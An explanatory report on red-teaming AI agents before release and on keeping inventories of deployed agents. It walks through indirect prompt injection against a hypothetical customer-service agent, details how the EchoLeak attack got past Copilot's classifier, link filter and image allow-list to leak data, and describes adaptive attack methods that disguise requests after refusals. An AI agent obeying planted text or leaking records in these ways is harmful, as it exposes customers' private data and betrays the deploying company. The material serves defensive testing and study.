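# Adversarial testing of AI agents before deployment, and what system inventories contribute

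## AI agents, the attacks on them, and the decision to release

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, such as search, email or a database. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and complete tasks on websites. The field has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, similarly defines an agent in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user.

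Some AI agents read text from strangers and can also act on a company's systems. An attacker can hijack such an agent by planting text in something it reads, or get it to disclose data the attacker has no right to see. Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, is the attempt to make a system fail in the way an attacker would want. A system inventory is a maintained record of the AI systems an organisation runs, with their owners, purposes and access. An organisation needs both before it deploys an agent, because testers can only attack the agents they know about, and listing an agent in the inventory doesn't show that it can withstand an attack.

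### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's task and any material the task concerns into one sequence of text, the prompt, and feeds it to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a request, in a fixed format, to call a particular tool with particular inputs. If the output is a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and feeds the whole prompt to the model again. This cycle repeats until the output contains no request.

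A hypothetical company lets an agent handle its customer-service inbox. The agent has three tools, which open incoming email, look up customer records and send replies. In its standing instructions, the company tells the agent to answer politely and to include details from the records when a question calls for them. A customer writes to ask when her order will arrive. The model first outputs a request to open the message, then a request for the customer's record, and finally a request to send a reply with the delivery date. No employee reads the reply before it goes out.

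By the second step, the customer's message is in the same prompt as the company's instructions. Both now influence what the agent does next, even though a stranger wrote the message.

### Why planted text can act as an instruction

Older software had a version of this problem and largely solved it. Many websites used to paste visitors' input straight into database queries, so an attacker could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the query language. The remedy was the parameterised query, which keeps the input separate from the command so that the database cannot run the input, whatever it contains.

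David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have an equivalent remedy because of how they work. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that process marks which tokens are commands and which are data. Engineers can only add that distinction on top.

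Developers try to defend their models against prompt injection. OpenAI trains its models to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones (*Understanding prompt injections*, 2025). Microsoft (2025) marks or encodes outside text so that the model can distinguish it more easily, and runs a classifier, a second model that checks for injected instructions before they reach the main one. Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to work but don't guarantee that it will fail. A deterministic defence rules out a particular attack by design, whatever the model's output, for instance by denying the agent access to a file. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's view that some of these attacks will probably persist.

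Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if the attacker plants it in content the agent reads. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls the indirect form agent hijacking. The customer-service agent's user is the company, so an attack that arrives by email is indirect, even when the attacker writes to the agent's own address.

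In such an attack, the attacker could send what looks like an ordinary enquiry but contains hidden instructions, perhaps in white text on a white background, to fetch another customer's record and include it in the answer. When the agent opens the message, the hidden text enters the prompt. If the model treats that text as part of the job, it next requests the other customer's record. The harness runs the lookup because the agent has permission to read the database. It adds the record to the prompt, and the model then makes one more request, which sends the record to the attacker as a reply. Every tool has worked as its makers intended. A log of the tool calls would list an email opened, a record fetched and an answer sent, just as it would for the customer with the late order.

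Limiting each lookup to the sender's own record would help, provided the attacker cannot forge someone else's address. David C recommends a general form of this rule, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. This general form came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The model may still follow the planted text, but the database will not return another person's record. Letting the agent reply only to the sender would not help, because here the sender is the attacker.

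Data extraction means getting an agent to disclose information that the recipient has no right to see. It does not require prompt injection. Someone can pose as another customer and ask for the address on file, without planting a hidden task, and succeed if the agent fails to check who is asking. An agent can also leak data with no attacker present, by copying too much of a record into an ordinary reply. Prompt injection, in turn, does not always extract data. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who tricks an assistant into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. A test for one failure can therefore miss the other.

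### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single email could draw confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in their paper *EchoLeak* that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

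An attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, meaning the text in its prompt at the time, according to the researchers' own disclosure, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). This included the whole conversation so far, any documents and messages that Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

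"Zero-click" means that the employee did not need to follow a link or do anything else with the attacker's email. The planted text took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question for which it retrieved that email. Aim Labs made this likely by writing one long message that touched on many everyday office subjects. This condition gave little protection to a company that had bought Copilot so that its staff would ask it questions.

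The researchers got past all four protections. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because it read like a note to a human colleague. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed some ways of writing them, so an answer could include an image whose web address contained the stolen data, which a browser would load without a click. The page allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch outside addresses on request. Finally, Copilot normally names its sources, but the planted text led it to leave out the email.

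The link filter and the list of approved sites are ordinary web software, so testing the language model alone, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the gaps through which the data leaked.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw was made public on 11 June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected. The vulnerability record, in the copy kept by GCVE (2025), includes a 14 June entry from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also lists no exploitation. The evidence therefore shows that EchoLeak worked on a live product, but not that criminals used it. The record also gives two severity scores on a ten-point scale, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both assessors agreed that an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user, but they differed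 over whether the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could also alter data.

Customers would have had trouble detecting a leak themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail. In ShadowLeak, the request carrying the data came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have no record of it.

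Both products fit a pattern that Willison (2025) said, on the day of publication, had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributed it to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum's brief mentions a proposal to bar any agent from having all three at once. For an email agent, it suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, limiting access to the inbox, or sending only to approved recipients.

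The customer-service agent has all three by design, because its job is to read messages from strangers, look up private records and reply. It is also easier to exploit than Copilot in one respect, because an attacker can use its reply tool to get data out. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the researchers needed the image to do this.

### What the developer can test and what only the deployer can

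The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer uses it with particular data and permissions. Several companies may share these roles. In the EchoLeak case, OpenAI developed the underlying model, GPT-4; Microsoft developed the agent around it; and Microsoft's customers deployed the agent.

A model developer can attack its own model with resources that outsiders lack. In a post on its Atlas browser, OpenAI lists full access to the model's internals, close knowledge of its own defences, and the computing power to search for new attacks on a large scale. It also says its internal and external red teams have spent thousands of hours on prompt injection alone. OpenAI uses their findings in further training and in monitors that block known attacks, which benefits every company that builds on the model.

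But the developer of a general model does not know that one customer will connect it to a database of home addresses and another to a public list of opening hours. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes the same injection in two settings. It does limited harm in an agent with narrow permissions and a tightly closed environment, but could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes to the system in one with broad access to files and stored passwords. Both agents may use the same model, and it may be equally likely to follow the planted text in each. A developer's test therefore measures the model only under the developer's conditions, and a deployer cannot infer from the result how likely its own customers' records are to leak.

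For the customer-service agent, only the company can test whether the lookup tool returns records that the sender should not see, or whether the reply tool will send an account number to an unknown address. The company also has to test human approval itself, because no developer can measure whether the company's staff would notice someone else's record in a draft reply. In Outlook, Copilot drafts a message and the user has to approve and send it, which Microsoft considers a very effective check on both data theft and unintended actions. The Frontier Model Forum is more doubtful in its brief, because people who approve one request after another may click through without reading, leaving only an illusion of oversight.

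A deployer can do less to repair what it finds. It can change permissions, remove tools and add approval steps, but it cannot retrain the model or, if the agent runs on a vendor's servers, fix the vendor's software. To the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting would have stopped EchoLeak. A customer who had found the leak could have reported it and restricted the use of Copilot until it was fixed. Microsoft fixed it by changing the running service, without any action by its customers. A vendor that can do this can also change an agent's behaviour after the deployer has tested it.

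Governments nonetheless expect organisations that adopt AI agents to anticipate what could go wrong and to maintain continuing visibility and assurance. These responsibilities appear in joint guidance that six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026), in the text published by ASD's ACSC, the Australian co-author.

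### Three questions before release

A deployment gate is a checkpoint where a system must meet stated conditions before it goes into use. Whoever decides whether to release the customer-service agent first needs to know which systems exist. An inventory records that this agent runs, who is responsible for it, that it can read the whole customer database and that it can send email unsupervised. It would also have helped on 11 June 2025, when any company that read about EchoLeak had to work out whether it used Copilot and what Copilot could access.

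Adversarial tests show how each system behaves under attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Static attacks come from a fixed list, while in adaptive attacks the tester revises each attempt in response to the system's defences. The choice of goal matters as much as the choice of attack. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security, so planted text that makes the agent fetch another customer's record would qualify, but text that only makes a reply ruder would not.

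No test can determine how much failure is acceptable, so the organisation has to set a threshold, the test result that separates release from refusal or from release under restrictions. Any agent that reads outside content will carry some residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after testing and repair, and a named person has to accept or refuse that risk. David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, and the six agencies likewise ask organisations to consider lower-risk ways of handling repetitive tasks. A company that cannot accept leaking even one customer's record might keep the agent but remove its lookup tool, or have staff handle the inbox instead.

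## What a system inventory shows and what it leaves unknown

Whoever decides whether to release the customer-service agent works from its entry in the company's inventory. Someone must write that entry and update it as the agent changes. Some organisations, including US federal agencies, do this because the law requires it. Others do it because they cannot secure or switch off software they do not know they have.

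### From discovery to retirement

The work starts with finding the agents. Many are easy to find because a department bought a product or requested database access, which left a record. Agents that employees build for themselves are harder to find. Large companies run automatic software inventories on staff computers, but these collect installation records and can miss a home-made agent, which may be a text file of a few dozen lines that nobody installed.

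In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared what two agents left behind on one Windows workstation. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left six types of evidence, including an installation record, settings and a history of use. A short Python script with the same behaviour left only two types, a connection to a model provider and a command shell (the program through which it ran commands), and both disappear when the script ends.

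Searching for programs that connect to an outside service and run commands raises false alarms, because many ordinary programming tools do both. Canale and Soulis tried two simple rules based on this behaviour, and each flagged four of nine harmless programs. Their own detector, which also checks whether the outside service is an AI provider, flagged none of the nine and found each of twelve test agents in most runs. But these were synthetic agents on a single machine, scanned seconds after they started, and the researchers had already used some of the same cases to correct the detector's errors. The detector did worse in harder conditions. It found an agent that connected only occasionally in 15 of 40 scans, and it missed both a script that had finished before the scan and one that reached its model through an unknown relay.

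A scan of staff computers would not find the customer-service agent if it ran on a vendor's servers. The company would have to look through its cloud accounts, its invoices, and the logs of which accounts query the customer database.

Once someone has found an agent, the organisation decides whether to keep it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unapproved systems, which their organisations phased out, replaced, or kept under the management of the IT department or a business unit. An agent that stays gets its own inventory entry, so the organisation has to decide what counts as one agent. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a security product, counts each combination of a user, a device and a type of agent. A coding assistant on forty laptops would therefore count as at least forty agents, while a purchasing department would count one product. Giving each configuration its own entry makes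 sense for planning tests, because the same product can do far more harm with some permissions than with others.

The entry then needs to name an owner, a person with the authority to change the agent or switch it off. For the customer-service agent, that would be the head of customer service rather than the engineer who built it, because she can decide to have staff answer the email instead.

Classifying the agent by risk means judging how much harm it could do, so that testers can start with the worst cases. Specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote the guidance described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. It places the greatest risk in agents that combine all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta, which puts the customer-service agent in the top class. The class is a judgement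 about possible harm, made before anyone has attacked the agent, so being in the lowest class does not mean an agent has passed a test.

Keeping an inventory up to date is hard because an agent can change without anyone in the company touching it. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at Australian infrastructure operators. Several managers said that vendors had switched on AI features in products their organisations already used. The inventory still listed an approved product, but nobody had assessed what it could now do.

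To retire an agent, the company revokes its credentials before closing its inventory entry. If the company deleted the entry first, the agent could still have access to the customer database without appearing in the inventory.

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show what happens when retirement falls behind. Agents can write scripts and set up other tools, some of which are agents themselves. Suppose an organisation retires a share δ of its unapproved tools each month, a fraction φ of those tools are agents, and each of these creates σ new tools a month. Leaving aside the tools that employees add, the stock changes each month by a factor of

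1 − δ + σφ

and it grows exponentially once σφ exceeds δ. In the researchers' illustration σφ is 0.10. An organisation that retires 5% of its tools a month then faces unlimited growth, while one that retires 15% ends up with a steady ten tools per employee. The numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. Whatever its value, an organisation can only retire on purpose what it has already found.

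### What a tester needs from the record

A tester who receives only an agent's name and owner cannot plan an attack on it. The table lists the fields a test plan depends on, filled in for the customer-service agent.

| Field | Entry for the customer-service agent | Why a tester needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Head of customer service; answers questions about orders | To know who acts on the findings and what normal behaviour is |
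| Model and version | A vendor's general model, release of 3 March | An attack that fails on one version may work on another |
| Standing instructions | Revision 14: answer politely, include details from the records when a question calls for them | Attacks have to compete with these instructions |
| Tools | Open incoming email, look up customer records, send replies | They determine what a hijacked agent could do |
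| Identity and permissions | Its own account; reads every customer record; writes to any address; no human approval | They set the limits of the damage |
| Data within reach | Names, home addresses, orders, past messages | To choose what the attacker will try to steal |
| Sources of untrusted content | Incoming email and attachments; delivery notes that customers type into their own records | These are the places to plant text |
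| Last test and what it covered | 12 August, on revision 12 of the instructions; 300 planted emails from a fixed list, aimed at another customer's record. Not covered: attachments, delivery notes, adaptive attacks, impersonation | To see what remains untested |

The delivery notes are easy to overlook if a tester thinks of untrusted content only as email. A customer could type an instruction there, and the agent would read it days later when its lookup tool retrieved it from the company's own database.

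The permissions field should list everything the agent's account can do, including anything its instructions forbid. According to guidance described by Help Net Security, instructions can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", and the company should enforce the limits in its existing access system. If the company merely instructed the agent to look up only the sender's record, the field would still have to read "every customer record".

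The last row shows that the company has revised the instructions twice since the test. A plain "yes" under "tested" would not have shown these revisions or what the test left out.

### Why a record is not a safety finding

An inventory entry is a claim that a system exists and has certain properties, which anyone can check in the account, settings and logs. Someone has to attack the agent to support a safety finding, because the finding is about behaviour, specifically how many times one configuration failed under stated attacks.

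An accurate entry does not imply a good result. A reader cannot work out from the first seven rows of the table how often the agent obeys a planted email. Two agents with equally complete entries could differ only in the version of their model, and one might resist nearly every attack while the other gave in to half of them.

An agent that did well in testing may still be missing from the inventory. An employee might install a coding agent that its developer has tested for months, and not report it. The developer's findings still hold, but the employer does not know that the agent is on the laptop or which files it can open, and has nobody to contact when a flaw becomes public.

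An entry can support a narrow conclusion about safety when it shows that an agent is unable to do something. If the customer-service agent had no tool for looking up records and no other way to reach them, a planted email could not make it fetch one. But this conclusion depends on the permissions, which someone has to verify in the system itself, and it covers only the attacks that those permissions make impossible. The company still needs to test everything the agent is able to do.

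A field marked "tested" records only that a test took place, but readers tend to take it as a finding about the agent. Suppose the company's testers had sent twenty emails asking outright for someone else's address, and the agent had refused each time. The field would be marked the same way if they had spent a month on adaptive attacks. Its usefulness depends on what the testers tried, how often, and against which configuration.

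The inventory and the tests also depend on each other. A deployment gate has no effect on an agent that nobody submits to it. If someone in the sales department writes a script that reads a shared inbox and drafts offers, it goes into use as soon as they run it, and no threshold applies. Any change to an agent's tools or permissions also makes its inventory record out of date. Suppose the company gives the customer-service agent a fourth tool, for issuing refunds. Until someone updates the entry, a tester who relies on it will not try to obtain a refund by planting an email. The August result applies to the version with three tools, which the company no longer runs. Whoever sets the gate has to decide which changes require a new test.

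### Two hundred agents

Suppose a company runs 200 agents. Its inventory lists 150 of them, its testers have attacked 60, and 48 passed. The company can truthfully report a pass rate of 80% (48 of 60), but only 24% of its agents (48 of 200) have passed.

Twelve agents failed. Another 90 are in the inventory but untested, and 50 are missing from it, so 140 agents have no result. The true pass rate across all 200 agents could be anywhere from 24% (48 agents), if none of those 140 would pass, to 94% (188 agents), if all of them would. The tests alone cannot narrow this range. Applying the 80% pass rate to the whole company would require the 60 tested agents to be a random sample of the 200, but the missing 50 could not have been selected. The 80% could be too low if testers began with the most dangerous agents, since they may have left the easier ones for later, or too high if they relied on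 owners to volunteer agents, since those owners probably expected their agents to pass.

The company might instead report passes as a share of listed agents, which gives 32%. This figure is less misleading, but a manager whose bonus depended on it would have a reason not to look for unlisted agents. If a search turned up the missing 50, the company would know more than before, yet the figure would fall to 24%, while the 80% would not change. Reporting the raw counts, with the date of the last search, avoids this incentive.

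The company does not know its total number of agents, but can estimate this with a second search that does not draw on the inventory. Suppose a review of network logs finds 80 agents, 60 of which are already in the inventory. The inventory then lists three quarters of the agents that the review found. If the inventory's 150 agents are also about three quarters of all agents, the total is about 150 ÷ 0.75, or 200. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many in a second catch are marked. The method assumes that an agent missing from the inventory is as likely as any other to appear in the logs. Both searches will probably miss a home-made script that runs for a few seconds, so the true total would tend to be higher than the estimate.

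### Evidence on unregistered agents

The best independent evidence on how much of their own AI use organisations miss comes from Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 people, mostly executives and senior managers, at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services. Participants at 26 of the 27 reported shadow AI, meaning AI use that the organisation had not approved. The other operator had blocked such tools early. One participant put usage at "close to 80 or 90% of people".

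Almost all of this was staff typing questions into public chatbots. Participants reported no unapproved agents, and several explicitly ruled them out. That counts against the idea that such agents were everywhere by early 2026, at least in tightly regulated companies, but it is weak evidence that there were none. Participants could only report what they had noticed, and their monitoring mostly caught visits to public AI services and document uploads. One described colleagues building their own systems to answer questions from company documents, which management discovered only when the builders wanted to share them. Others said that administrators could install whatever they liked. Canale and Soulis would expect an agent to go unseen in these circumstances.

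Security vendors publish much higher figures. One vendor, quoted by Canale and Soulis, found that 50.8% of developers across nearly 10,000 developer environments had installed at least one MCP server, and that some of these servers were missing from the central inventory. An MCP server is a program that gives agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The same vendor reports that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's "AI footprint", which includes much besides agents. If that held for agents, the invented company with 150 of its 200 agents on record would have an unusually complete inventory. But the vendor sells discovery software and drew the estimate from its own customers, who presumably bought the product because they suspected a gap.

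Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen* that another vendor, the security company Knostic, found 1,862 MCP servers open to the internet. The researchers checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. This finding shows that the servers were exposed, but not whether they were missing from their owners' inventories. Some owners may have had them in their inventories all along but configured them badly, in which case the inventories worked and no one tested the configuration.

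None of these sources gives a rate of unregistered agents that another company could adopt. Each company has to search its own systems, and the CSIRO interviews suggest that the search should cover features its vendors have added as well as what its staff have built.

### The AI Agent Index

A company that buys an agent might hope to fill in the last row of its record from what the developer has published. The AI Agent Index, a public research catalogue of deployed agents, gives a rough idea of how much of that row it could fill. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) presents the first edition, released in February 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest, which covers fewer agents in more depth and describes them as they stood on 31 December 2025.

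Staufer and colleagues used language models with web search to find 95 candidate agents and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things as well as read them, and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming, and either widely searched for or made by a prominent or highly valued developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and a second person reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

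The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were most common in the fields a tester would look at first, those on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 were empty. For enterprise platforms, on which a company would be likely to build a customer-service agent, 69 of 104 of these fields were empty, the highest share.

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results of internal safety tests. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, in which a developer reports how it evaluated a system. These four cards came from three developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents, and documented outside tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, which are products of Anthropic and OpenAI.

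The count of four may be too high. According to the same paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent, only that agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have dedicated cards. Claude Code is the only agent with an entry in all eight safety fields, but its entry for internal evaluations refers to the system card of its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents. A filled field can also contain very little information. For Breeze, its platform for building business agents, HubSpot reports that an outside firm carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), but it publishes neither the method nor the results.

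Because the researchers used only public information, an empty field does not mean that nobody tested the agent. They write "None found" where they found nothing and "None" for a confirmed absence, and a company could use the same convention in its own inventory. A developer may test thoroughly but keep the results private or show them only to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The Index therefore measures how much testing developers disclose, which may be less than they do. For a buyer, this difference matters less than it might seem, because an unpublished result cannot go into the record until the vendor shares it.

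Publishing a developer's test results would not complete the record either, because those tests do not cover a customer's own tools and data. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers risk false assurance if they rely only on documents about the model. A system card for the customer-service agent's model would belong under "model and version", but the row for the last test would stay empty until someone adversarially tested the agent with its three tools and customer database access in place.

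### Component lists and registries

An inventory entry describes an agent as a whole, while a component list, or bill of materials, lists its parts. When someone discovers a flaw in one part, the owner can use these lists to find which systems contain it. Software suppliers have produced them for years. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes, in an updated set of minimum contents for all software, that lists for AI systems may need to include more.

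On 12 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI systems (G7, 2026). The document groups them into seven clusters (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). It is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026), and the French agency expects to adapt it as the technology changes (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

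For the customer-service agent, a component list would name the model and the software libraries in the harness. If researchers then reported a flaw in one of those libraries, the company could find every affected agent in minutes. The company would learn much less from the list about an attack by email. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that ordinary lists don't answer the most consequential question about an agent, "what is the system allowed to do?", and proposes an additional document on an agent's authority.

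Two other proposals include permissions in the list. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) covers skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. For each skill, it records a fingerprint of the contents, the permissions the skill declares, the other skills it needs, and any known vulnerabilities. The declared permissions are only the supplier's statement, so a tester would want to check them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sketches a list that also includes an agent's standing instructions and the tool servers it connects to, because a server can insert instructions into the prompt while the agent runs. A company whose agent used such a server would have to add it to the sources of untrusted content. The survey presents its list as a concept, without a working tool or an agreed standard.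 Its sample entry for a file server gives the version, the folders the server may read and write, and the date of the last audit. A reader can't tell from the date what the auditors tried, which is also the weakness of a bare "tested" field.

An agent registry, strictly speaking, is an inventory that other software consults while agents are running, though people sometimes use the term for an ordinary inventory. A database or mail server can refuse any agent whose identity is not in the registry. This would help a deployment gate limit agents that nobody submitted to it, because an unregistered agent could start but could not reach the customer records.

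The scheme works only if an agent can prove which entry is its own, and few agents on the open web can. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had stable, published identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify where the requests came from.

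A company's IT department can give each approved agent its own account, as it did for the customer-service agent. But an agent that an employee builds usually runs under that employee's login, with all of the employee's permissions, so the database can't distinguish its queries from the employee's own. The company could block scripts from using staff accounts, but that would also stop a lot of harmless automation, for the same reason that simple behavioural rules flag harmless programs.

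## How an agent is tested for prompt injection and data extraction

The August test of the customer-service agent covered older instructions and only a fixed list of emails, so the company needs a new test. The testers begin by writing a description of the attacker and a definition of success.

### Who the attacker is

A test result holds only for the kind of attacker the testers imitated, so they first specify what that attacker can influence. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) assumes an attacker who can write or influence the documents an agent retrieves and the results its tools return, but cannot edit the agent's standing instructions, its defences or the code that scores the test. It also assumes that the user's own request is harmless.

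*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks, also tests stronger and weaker attackers. The strongest attacker already controls part of the system, such as a tool, or is an insider with a valid login. The weaker attacker can only plant material in outside sources. Half of the 1,000 scenarios have no attacker and measure how much an agent leaks in ordinary use.

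The most likely attacker of the customer-service agent is a stranger with a customer account. They can send emails and attachments, type delivery notes into their own record, and read whatever the agent sends back, but they cannot log in to the database. Sending another email takes almost no effort, so they can keep trying until someone notices. The testers should also assume that the attacker has read the agent's standing instructions, because these can leak too.

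### A copy with real permissions and false customers

The testers attack a copy of the agent so that a successful attack harms nobody. The copy needs the same model version, instructions, tools and defences as the agent the company plans to release. The testers connect its tools to a database of invented customers and a mail server that stores outgoing messages instead of delivering them. The copy's account must be able to read every record in the test database, because the real account can read every record in the real one. If the testers restricted its permissions as a precaution, they would be testing a safer agent than the one customers will use.

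*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, runs each attempt in a new container, a disposable, sealed-off software environment. If attempts shared a container, a successful attack could alter a record or the agent's memory and affect the next attempt. Each container has read-only system files and limits on outgoing network traffic and computing power.

However, limiting outgoing traffic during a test can hide a leak. The EchoLeak attack sent stolen data out in a web request for an image. If a container blocked that request without recording it, the testers would see no leak, but the same agent would leak the data once deployed. Testers therefore need a log of every blocked request and its contents.

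Some testers have no copy of the agent to attack. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent that attacks running agents through conversation alone, so it works even when the tester cannot see the agent's code. To test for indirect injection, the tool puts an invented document containing a hidden instruction into a chat message. This shows whether the agent obeys text presented as a document. But the text never passes through an inbox, an attachment reader or a filter on incoming mail, any of which could stop an attack or let one through. The company can run a more realistic test by sending emails to its test inbox and typing notes into its test records.

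### Goals and scenarios

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests built on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as a bank and an office. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack that directs it to a different one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

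Testers have to define a successful attack precisely enough for a program to recognise it. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that the program usually checks the state of the environment after the run or the tool calls the agent made. "Steal customer data" is too vague to check this way, but a program can check whether a message containing the marker from customer B's record went to an address that does not belong to customer B. Writing the definition down before the test also stops testers from reclassifying near misses once they know the results.

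The attacker's goals in the test should include the harms the company fears most. CAISI found that AgentDojo lacked several serious goals, and added running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. It also recommends reporting the success rate for each goal separately. An attack that makes the agent send a stranger a harmless email has succeeded, but it does far less damage than one that makes the agent send the user's files.

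Suppose the company tests its agent against three attack goals: obtaining another customer's record, obtaining the agent's standing instructions, and getting the agent to send another customer a phishing link. The testers try each goal through two routes, the body of an email and a delivery note, during each of five ordinary tasks, such as answering a question about a late order or handling a request for an invoice. That makes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 scenarios.

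The delivery notes need their own scenarios because the agent might resist an instruction in a stranger's email but follow the same instruction in a record from the company's database. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines this kind of difference. It tests 13 models against attacks on two surfaces (places where an attacker can plant text) and scores both in the same way.

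### Static attacks, then adaptive ones

Testers start with static attacks, which take little effort to run and are easy to repeat. If they send revision 14 of the agent the same 300 emails that they sent revision 12 in August, they can see whether the changes made it easier to hijack. But a good result may only mean that the agent resists those particular emails, and real attackers can try something else. According to *AutoPI*, most published attack success rates still come from fixed sets of attacks.

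In the adaptive stage, the testers look at what the agent did and revise the attack. CAISI worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute, who helped develop new attacks by hand. The team wrote the attacks using a random subset of the user tasks and measured them on tasks it had held back. Without this separation, testers could tune an attack to one task and report a success rate that didn't apply to others. Public competitions recruit many more people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on one that covered agents for tool use, coding and operating a computer.

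Software can also revise attacks. In the Tencent tool, an attacking agent reads each reply before choosing its next message. It starts with direct requests and disguises them, for example as role play or encoded text, only after the target refuses. If the target lacks the ability that an attack needs, the tool sends at most one light probe and moves on. It also stops looking for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one instance.

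These rules save money, because every message to a hosted agent costs something, and they work well for finding flaws. But a tester who stops at the first success learns that the attack can work, not how often it does. To estimate the success rate, testers should fix the number of attempts in advance and complete them all.

Another approach treats the wording of an attack as an optimisation problem. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares two such methods, TAP and GCG. In TAP, a second model writes and refines attacks using only the target's responses. GCG needs access to the target model's internals, which the customer-service company does not have, so it cannot run GCG on its vendor's model. It could run GCG on a model whose internals are public and then try the resulting text on its own agent, but an attack that works on one model may not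 work on another.

### Scoring what the agent did

An agent can send someone's record to an attacker and still give its user an ordinary answer. In the competition just mentioned, attackers had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final response. Testers who read only the final response would count such a run as safe. They would also wrongly count a run as unsafe if the agent said it would send the record but never called the tool. The score therefore has to come from the stored outgoing mail, the database log and the list of tool calls.

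*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring how complete an agent's logs are, along with its rule violations and the final outcome. If the logs omit some tool calls, finding no violations in them is poor evidence that the agent committed none.

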